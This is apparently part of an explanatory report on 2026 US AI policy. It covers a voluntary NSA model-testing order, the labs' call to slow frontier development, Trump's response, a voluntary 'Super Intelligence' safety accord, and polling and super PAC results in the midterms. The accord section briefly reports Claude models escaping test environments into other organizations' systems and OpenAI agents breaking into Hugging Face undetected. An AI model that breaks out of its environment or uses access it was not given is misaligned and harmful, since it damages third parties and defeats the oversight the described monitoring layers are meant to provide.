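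It is hard to tell how much the postponement changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Either officials had already dropped the 90 days by then, or that was one of the few changes they made afterwards.

### What the June order does

The order asks developers to give the government early access to some models but doesn't require it. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. In outline, a developer asks the government whether a model it is building is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The government uses classified tests to measure the model's skill at cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency,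 which runs much of America's electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model before everyone else.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Suppose a lab plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. The government could get the model as early as 1 September, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so the lab would also meet the terms if it handed over the model on 30 September.

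The order is less clear about what happens if the tests go badly. If the National Security Agency found that a model could shut down a power grid, the order would give the agency no new power to stop the company from releasing it. Trump explicitly ruled this out in a clause at the end of the section on frontier models, under which nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration had considered letting the government refuse permission to release a model, a system Hassett compared to the one for drugs, but the order Trump signed doesn't require companies to get permission.

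The framework still has some value. Anthropic and OpenAI had held back dangerous models that spring without being ordered to, and a company willing to do that will probably also want to know what the government's experts think. Those experts know things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't, and they can tell a lab in confidence that its model would be useful against a particular kind of target. But the framework works best for cautious developers, who need it least. A reckless company can choose not to consult the government, and a Chinese company that publishes an open model has no reason to consult the National Security Agency first.

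The order's mandatory parts apply to the government itself. Officials responsible for military and intelligence networks had 30 days to start prioritizing those networks' cyber defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had the same time to issue binding directives to other agencies and to help get defensive tools, including the restricted models where appropriate, to places like rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It makes sense to help them because a small hospital has the same kind of software flaws as a large one and far fewer people to fix them.

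The Treasury also had to work with industry volunteers to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Without one, a dozen companies using the same model might all report the same flaw in the same program, while nobody checked a less popular program that a thousand water companies rely on. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which repairs should go out first. Trump separately told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

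These measures went beyond the 2025 Action Plan and changed who was in charge of testing frontier models. The Action Plan had given that job to the Commerce Department, whose AI center works openly with companies. Under the June order, a spy agency decides which models are dangerous, in consultation with the Commerce Department. That suits a problem involving secret knowledge of foreign hackers, but because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it fairly.

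By early August the framework was ready, and Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were taking part.

### The labs ask to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for much more than this in an essay on his website. He called for "pacing" the frontier, meaning that governments and companies should slow the development of the most advanced AI, by agreement or by law, without stopping it. He thought that people might lose control of AI and that companies and governments needed time to deal with this danger. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026) lists his proposals as independent supervision of how companies develop models, regulation of the whole industry, and an international agreement. His more detailed plan for a law came two months later.

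Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed with him, and so did Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. The same week, a researcher who had just left Anthropic told the BBC that people inside the AI companies were afraid of what the next two years would bring.

In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. That accusation fit less well now that the competitors wanted rules too, including Musk, who had spent years fighting Altman. Trump's allies in venture capital broadened the accusation. According to Basu, they saw the warnings as a cynical ploy by the dominant companies as a group to lock in favorable regulations.

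Whether slowing down would favor the dominant companies depends on the rule. If a law slowed only the leaders, their followers would catch up, so a company that wanted to protect its lead would be foolish to ask for it. If a law required every company approaching the frontier to pay for years of expensive supervision, the companies already there might benefit. Amodei's September proposals, as outlined, were compatible with either kind of law. The suspicion was therefore reasonable and justified checking the details of any future bill, but it was not evidence that the danger was invented.

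Sacks replied more simply that the labs should slow themselves down. A lab that does this alone loses ground to its rivals. American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so the labs could not be sure that a joint promise to release better models more slowly would be legal. They may need the government's help to slow down even if all of them want to.

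House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument on television on 13 September and rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would call the House back to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", but he did not think Congress understood the subject well enough yet. He first wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major labs to hold a summit and work out a common approach to safety. Johnson's position left more room for new rules than the president's did that day.

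### Trump, the "Hoax Buster"

The people asking to slow AI development included the heads of the companies Trump was counting on to win the AI race. When reporters in Ireland asked him about the warnings, he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." He did not say who the negative forces were.

On Monday 14 September, Trump posted a series of messages on Truth Social. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stirring up panic and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a Los Angeles conference run by Sacks's podcast. Trump told the audience of thousands over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

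Trump's argument about guardrails has a weakness even for people who admire him, because a president's judgment protects the country only while he is in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a law would remain in effect after that.

In the posts and remarks that Basu quotes, Trump uses the word "hoax" rather than "doomer". Calling someone a doomer suggests that they are too gloomy but may be sincere, while calling something a hoax suggests that somebody is lying. Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had also alleged deceit the week before, when they suggested that the alarm was a conspiracy, or "psyop" (a military term for psychological operations), connected to the election and to competition from open-source AI. For that to be true, many people would have to be lying, including researchers who gave up well-paid jobs.

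Basu plausibly explains why AI appealed so strongly to a president known for avoiding email. It gave him a race with China that America was winning, enormous buildings to point to, rich men competing for his attention and a rising stock market. Basu concludes that Trump was an accelerationist from the start and had now come to see the boom as his own. Someone with that view would take a warning about AI as an insult to his record.

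Vice President JD Vance also answered reporters' questions that Monday, but he sounded at odds with the rest of the administration. A video clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted that day shows him saying that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it felt "like a bit of a trojan horse". He had made a similar point in Paris in February 2025, when he warned governments to be suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules. This time he didn't name any companies or explain what hidden purpose he suspected.

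But Vance also said that there were "obviously risks to AI", and that the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he hoped Congress and the White House would agree on any rules, so that they would last. He cited China as a reason for care and did not endorse a pause. Trump and Vance could both be described as opposing the labs' request, but Vance was suspicious of the solution, while Trump denied that there was a problem.

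### The new name and the accord

On 29 September Trump hosted top technology executives at the White House, which gave Johnson at least part of the summit he had asked for. Two documents came out of that day.

The White House first changed the government's name for the technology, through the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the new name as the government's preferred term for official documents and communications. The name doesn't change what any system can do or what a company may build.

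The new name makes conversation about the subject more confusing. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for decades to mean AI that exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, which many of them think would be dangerous. Under the order, the word also covers a program that sorts mail at a veterans' hospital. Six days before the order, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had introduced their bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill has its own definition, so the new name wouldn't affect how a court read it, but a voter who has learned the government's vocabulary could easily think that Sanders and Casar want to ban all AI. Trump may not have intended this. He likes to rename things and may just have thought that "artificial" sounded second-rate.

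The second document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, two pages long including the signatures. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

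- Internal controls watch what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and they should also keep the model from breaking into other people's systems.
- A separate team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
- An independent auditor from outside the company checks the controls again.
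- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges guard against false accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires most of this. Accountants follow detailed public standards, a government agency can punish the company, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has a similar structure but no penalties. AI auditing also has no settled standards yet, so two honest auditors could disagree about whether the same model's controls are good enough.

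The accord creates no legal obligations. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. If Meta ignored all four layers, the worst consequence under the accord would be embarrassment. California's SB 53 requires less elaborate checks but carries fines.

The first layer responds to earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and then into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Under the accord, OpenAI's controls should catch such an escape, the second team should have tested beforehand whether they would, and the outside auditor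 should have checked the second team's work. If everyone did this well, OpenAI would probably notice much sooner. But as Mascellino describes the arrangement, the reports go to the company's own board, so the public might still hear of an escape only if the company announced it.

Amodei got part of what he had asked for 17 days earlier. All six companies accepted the outside auditor, which is a weak form of independent supervision. He got no regulation of the industry and no international agreement, and none of the four layers slows anyone down. The signatories, including Trump, accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that a clever president was the only guardrail AI needed.

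Vance had moved closer to the president's position by then. At the White House on the day of the accord, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton in charge, making Clayton the administration's second AI czar. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate had confirmed him as director of national intelligence in July.

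Trump wrote that the Force would coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead and protect the interests of all Americans. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he also wanted it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, companies that run critical infrastructure, and the AI companies. Including religious organizations was a small gesture toward the Republicans who had complained that the president listened only to technology investors.

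Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the Force would report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, and recommendations will follow on how agencies could respond better. Riley adds that the recommendations concern only powers that agencies already hold. The Force's assignment does not include designing a new law or a licensing system. Democrats will control Congress by the time the Force reports, and they may be writing a law themselves.

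Under its charter, the Force is to plan for AI-enabled threats to society "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". Andreessen and Sacks had made regulatory capture the main charge against people who wanted AI rules, and preventing it became one of the Force's official duties. The charter doesn't mention the opposite danger, that companies might persuade the government not to regulate them when it should.

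The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who runs the government's personnel office. Vance and the secretaries of defense and the treasury are also members. Ferguson's presence could matter because his agency enforces antitrust law and would have a say in whether the labs could agree to slow down together.

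A few days before Trump announced the Force, Clayton told CNBC that no American should think a coordinated slowdown was "a good strategy". He called AI a national security issue and told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An intelligence chief naturally worries about what a foreign government could do with better AI than America's. That worry can equally justify watching American models closely and building them faster.

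### Did the policy really change?

On one reading, the policy stayed the same throughout the year and Trump made concessions when he needed to. The White House encouraged this reading in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June order, which called Trump "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history" and listed the repeal of Biden's policies, the Action Plan and the attack on state laws as his earlier achievements. The concessions also came at convenient moments. The order followed the alarm over Mythos and GPT-5.5, and the accord followed the labs' call for pacing, five weeks before the midterm elections. Each time, Trump asked companies for things they were already doing or were willing to do.

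Trump's first comment after the elections also supports this reading. Republicans lost Congress on 3 November. Two days later he wrote, "As President, I am 100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". He promised to work with states that wanted to become rich "by having them" and said that only foolish leaders would refuse. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (Porter, 2026) took the post as praise for AI in general, but "having them" makes more sense if Trump was thinking of data centers. Either way, he was not made more cautious by losing an election in which several winning Democrats had attacked his technology policies. He blamed the Democrats' victory for a fall in the stock market.

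But a president who only wanted to calm people down would not need classified tests. The June order gave the National Security Agency and the Treasury real work with short deadlines, and the public would never see most of that work, so the order would have been a poor way to win votes. Trump then gave the czar's job to his intelligence chief. The White House's position on cyberattacks really did change, but the change was narrow. The June order deals with people who use AI to break into computers. The danger that an AI might break out on its own appears only in the accord, where Trump left it to the companies. In 2026 the White House did very little for people who fear that AI will escape human control, and even less for those who fear for their jobs.

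The two readings are fairly compatible. An accelerationist who wants American AI to win has good reason to protect American hospitals and power stations from it, and to stop rivals from stealing it. Security measures that don't delay a release don't interfere with his goals. Security and acceleration would conflict if a model were so dangerous that protecting the country meant keeping it off the market when its maker wanted to sell it. In the spring the makers held their models back themselves, so Trump did not have to choose between the two.

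The changes of direction could also reflect rivalry among Trump's advisers. Sacks left in March, and within a couple of months Hassett was comparing AI to drugs. Then Trump postponed the order, and the period shrank from 90 days to 30. In September Vance talked about smart regulation on the same day that Trump talked about a hoax. These events would fit a pattern in which officials who wanted more control gained influence for a while and then lost it. But Sacks left around the time the new models appeared, and the models alone could explain why officials started to worry. The public record doesn't show who persuaded Trump to wait in May or who shortened the period.

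The advisers probably affected details like the number of days. They probably had less influence on the overall direction, because it stayed the same when a very different kind of person took the job. Sacks, an investor who thought the dangers were exaggerated, told the labs to slow down on their own if they were so worried. Clayton, an intelligence chief whose job is to take threats seriously, told them not to slow down at all.

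## What do polls and the 2026 midterms show about voters?

Most American voters in both parties distrust AI and want stricter rules for the companies that make it, but few of them chose a candidate for that reason. In the midterms of 3 November 2026, the best-known super PAC network opposed to AI regulation lost almost every competitive race it entered, and voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. These results are weak evidence of support for the people called doomers, because nearly everyone who backed Republicans in close races lost that night, and the local measures were about data center buildings rather than AI regulation.

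### What voters want done about AI

In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies published a detailed survey, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). The institute, a conservative group, had already warned publicly against preemption, so it had a stake in the answers. Toscano and Stone questioned almost 6,200 Americans, some in a national sample and the rest in Michigan and five Republican states. They tried to word the questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favor of the AI industry.

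Toscano and Stone asked voters which of four descriptions came closest to their view of AI. The results were 36% for "a big threat", 35% for "concerning", 21% for "intriguing" and 8% for "exciting". They also showed people quotations without naming the sources. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen that spreading AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. When Sacks called for clearing away red tape so that American companies win, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. More people agreed with Josh Hawley's claim that AI works "against the working man" (44%) and with Pope Leo XIV's request that AI's builders cultivate moral discernment (60%).

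The Pope's lead is weak evidence, since an accelerationist could agree with him too. Hawley's nine-point lead over Sacks is better evidence, because both men made claims that people dispute. But more than two in five voters took neither side on Sacks's statement, so many had no firm view about the central accelerationist argument.

About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to have to report layoffs caused by AI. A smaller majority, 62%, wanted to leave states free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. Majorities of both Trump and Harris voters from 2024 supported these policies.

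Toscano and Stone also asked about the kind of disaster that doomers warn about. If an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 69% would impose major fines on the company, almost the same share as for an AI that gave instructions to a terrorist (70%). Only 43% would do so for an AI that gave wrong study help. Most voters think companies should pay for catastrophes, but these answers don't show whether they expect any.

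Questions about stopping AI are harder to interpret than questions about regulating it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, published a survey of 2,000 adults. In it, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The 64% includes people who would lift a ban as soon as scientists were satisfied, so it overstates support for Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill, which calls for a permanent ban.

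Bans on new data centers are very popular. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building them (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community in a Gallup survey that May. People who gave either answer may still want AI companies to train better models somewhere else.

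Unease about AI differs little by party. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers. A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago found growing concern about AI's effect on the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented that concern as a rare point of agreement between the parties.

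People can hold a strong opinion without voting on it, so Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment. They described a candidate for Congress to each respondent and asked whether the candidate's position on AI would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for that person. They chose the candidate's party and position at random, so that any difference between the groups would come from the description. Candidates of both parties gained support when they wanted AI companies held liable for harm to children. Trump voters nationally were close to neutral on preemption and on faster permits for data centers' power supply, but those in the surveyed states were more hostile, especially in Michigan and Louisiana.

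This is good evidence of the effect's direction but much weaker evidence of its size. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching votes "with a grain of salt". A respondent who has heard one fact about an imaginary candidate will react to that fact. Real voters also know about prices, abortion, the president and what the candidate looks like. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported that 84% of registered voters told Pew in October that the economy was very important to their midterm vote.

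### The super PACs

Two networks, each with ties to a frontier lab, spent most of the AI money in these elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved. Public First, which formed a few months later to oppose it, wants binding rules for frontier labs. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.

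Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave money on condition that the nonprofit not use it on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own, and Anthropic employees gave to the network's super PACs. The condition is probably less restrictive than it sounds, because if a company pays for a group's staff and general campaigning, other donors' money can go to candidates.

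Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans, so the same donors can fund opposite messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examines more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded ad promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan is about AI, so a voter persuaded by either ad was not endorsing the donors' AI policy.

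Gage separates both networks from two smaller groups of AI populists. Guardrails Alliance takes money from people who work in the AI industry, the American Federation of Teachers and a national association of professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. Public First supports friendly candidates in both parties, while the populist groups mostly attack candidates and want politicians to be embarrassed by the industry's money.

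By October, Leading the Future was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and that Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected. An aide to another large donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving at all. The network even spent $200,000 on a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Sam Altman concluded that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

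News reports give very different totals for this spending, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest total.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits by late September, spent or unspent | Campaign Legal Center |
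| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $72.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs for or against candidates, up to 6 November | Gage |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks' spending in primaries only | Sledge |

The $180 million includes money that nobody has spent on an election. Leading the Future alone finished with just over $20 million in the bank, and nonprofits can spend their donations on lobbying and research. The $79 million and $72.3 million figures come from two trackers that probably count different groups as AI super PACs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) supports the $79 million figure. It puts combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million and crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

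All of these totals predate the 3 December deadline for committees' post-election reports, so they may rise a little, but they will still be small by the standards of the election. Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026) reports that, according to the new filings, Trump's super PAC had spent $471 million. That is about six times as much as all the AI super PACs combined.

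### The New York primary

More than two-fifths of the two networks' primary money was spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. He was running for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan, which elects Democrats so reliably that the June primary effectively decided the seat. According to Sledge, the networks spent $21.3 million on the race. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million to defeat Bores, and Public First spent the rest, about $13 million, to help him. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million, possibly because her figure includes allied groups.

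Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, much of it against a few prominent critics of crypto. When those critics lost, other politicians learned to be careful. The method is efficient because a group only has to beat a few opponents and make sure the others know why they lost.

Bores was a poor choice of candidate to make an example of. Months before the primary, Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* that the attacks were raising Bores's profile and bringing him donations. His proposals were moderate enough for many people in the industry to accept, so attacking him also made the industry look unreasonable. Leicht expected people to keep arguing about the money's effect even if Bores lost, and that doubt would make his defeat less frightening to others.

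Bores lost to Micah Lasher, and the result was as hard to interpret as Leicht had predicted. Bores's side had more money, which suggests that the AI money was not decisive, though he might have lost by more without it. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, which Leading the Future opposes and had spent $8 million in the race to prevent.

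The primary therefore provides little evidence about whether voters want AI regulated. Both leading candidates wanted regulation, and Manhattan Democrats preferred the one the AI companies were not fighting over.

### What the money bought in November

After New York the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. A super PAC that backs candidates who are sure to win gets some goodwill and an impressive record. White gives the example of Fairshake, which claimed to have backed the winner in 92% of its races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

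All three Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in competitive general elections lost: Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. It spent the most on Graham. Gage found $3.2 million in spending for her in federal records, while Stan reports $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to the network. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran ads accusing her of caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living. The industry's support may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews more to attack.

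Public First's Democrats won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in San Francisco. But four of its Republicans lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future, a network that wants fewer AI rules than Public First does.

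Gage names 13 candidates whom one of the two networks backed in these races. Predicting that everyone Public First backed would win and everyone Leading the Future backed would lose would have been right for eight of them. Predicting by party alone, with every Democrat winning and every Republican losing, would have been right for 12. The exception is Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican backed by Public First, who beat an independent.

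The AI populists had the best record. Gage credits them with 11 defeated targets out of 11, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, and his is the only defeat that a Democratic wave can't explain.

The wave explains the other nine losses fairly well. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) reports that 3 or 4% of general-election spending by the main Republican super PACs in House and Senate races ended up on the winning side, compared with 91 to 100% for the main Democratic ones. These are shares of dollars rather than races, so they give only a rough idea of the odds. If each of the nine Republicans had a 91% chance of losing, and the races were independent, the chance of all nine losing would be about 43%. Races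 in a national wave are not independent, which makes nine losses more likely still. Gage also warns that the money and the wave are hard to separate.

Crypto is a useful comparison because few people are thinking about data centers when they vote against a crypto-funded candidate. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, lost three of its four competitive general elections, and all three losing candidates were Republicans. White thinks the results show a backlash against heavy spending by technology companies. That may be part of the explanation, but the Republican Party's own super PACs, which don't carry any technology company's name, did just as badly.

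### Data centers on the ballot

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers on 3 November, according to the most careful count, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments. Six local votes earlier in the year had all gone against data centers too.

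Other counts differ because of when they were made or what they counted. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), written the day after the vote, reports that the industry won two contests. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a report of more than 30 localities in nine states, which counts places rather than measures. Wilmington, Ohio, for example, voted on four separate rezoning proposals but counts as one locality.

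The measures varied. Five were complete bans and 12 were partial ones, some of which covered only large data centers. Three towns in Maine voted for six-month pauses. Nine of the 40 defeats for data centers were in nonbinding votes. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and much of the country had none. The votes also took place only where somebody cared enough to put data centers on the ballot, often because a company wanted to build one there, so a random sample of American towns would vote against data centers less often than 40 times out of 41.

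Even so, the opposition is real and comes from both parties. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the political scientist and lawyer Nathaniel Persily looked at the areas that had voted for restrictions and saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans. Most Republicans in CBS News' exit poll also opposed a data center in their area, though they still voted for Republican candidates (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

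Members of Congress are more divided on data centers than their voters are. Newsweek scored every member's record on AI from 1, for a skeptic, to 5, for a booster. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A Republican voter who wanted to stop a data center could therefore do it more easily with a local ballot measure than by choosing between the parties.

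*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the main objections to data centers as electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. People have objected to power stations, airports and warehouses for similar reasons. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard some fears more specific to AI in his focus groups. People described data centers as "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When he told one group that data centers run GPS and Netflix, they replied that those already seemed to be working fine.

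### How much did AI affect the vote?

Polls can be cited to argue either way about whether AI mattered in the election. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. But in an NBC survey in October, only 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. After the election, Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%.

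These numbers don't contradict one another. A voter can say that prices, Trump, immigration and data centers were all major factors, but can name only one of them as the most important. Asking about a subject by name also reminds people of it, and it costs nothing to say yes. CBS News and Reason both describe the exit poll question as being about AI data centers, so the 56% should not be read as a share of voters who were worried about AI in general. (CBS also reported "over half", but American networks usually share one exit poll, so this is probably the same finding and not a second one.)

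Reason argued that the 3% understates the issue, because many people oppose data centers for fear of higher electricity bills and would have told a pollster they were mainly concerned about the cost of living. This is plausible, since electricity bills are part of the economy, which about four in ten voters named as the top issue in the Associated Press's survey, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About three in ten named the state of democracy. But the same argument could be made about almost anything that costs money, and people were angry about gas and grocery prices long before they were angry about data centers.

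Several winning Democrats campaigned heavily on data centers. The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all states previously run by Republicans, took hard lines on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, makes the same case about a surprise Democratic win in southern New Jersey. In a Hart Research exit poll, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers in battleground areas, though Climate Power, which publicized the poll, campaigns on the environment (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

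*Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters preferred Democrats on almost every subject, which makes their 21-point lead less impressive. Newsweek observed that 13 of the first 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters, but this tells us little without knowing how many of the surviving Republicans were boosters too. There must have been many, since the party averages 3.64 on data centers.

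Some evidence also weighs against a large effect. Reason reported that Democrats who put data centers at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation was that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could no longer gain by campaigning on them. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try the issue, in which case their results are weak evidence of the ads' effect.

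Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. Opposing data centers was evidently not enough to get a Republican reelected, though two cases prove very little, and Abbott may have changed his mind too late for voters to believe him.

The simplest explanation of the results doesn't involve AI. Most voters seemed exhausted by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), and CBS News (2026) found that the economic issues that had helped him in 2024 now hurt his party. AI probably contributed in places with an unpopular data center or an opponent like Graham, but nobody has shown that it decided control of either chamber of Congress.

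### Did the doomers win?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is fair, within limits. Leading the Future set out to make politicians afraid to regulate AI, and by November candidates in both parties were competing to sound skeptical. It failed regardless of how much AI moved votes, because politicians respond to what they think voters want. After 40 defeats out of 41, few will think voters want more data centers.

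The people who won on data centers want lower bills, less noise and a say in what gets built near them. Most of them are not doomers in the narrow sense of thinking that AI could kill everyone. A company can meet nearly all of their demands by building its next data center in another state, but doomers would gain very little from that.

Persily argued that broader anxiety about AI, including over what the companies' own executives say about lost jobs, affects how people see data centers. Voters can oppose a data center at the ballot box, which they can't do with a language model. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. If Persily is right, opposition to data centers should persist even where companies pay for their own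 electricity and water, though no one has yet tested this properly.

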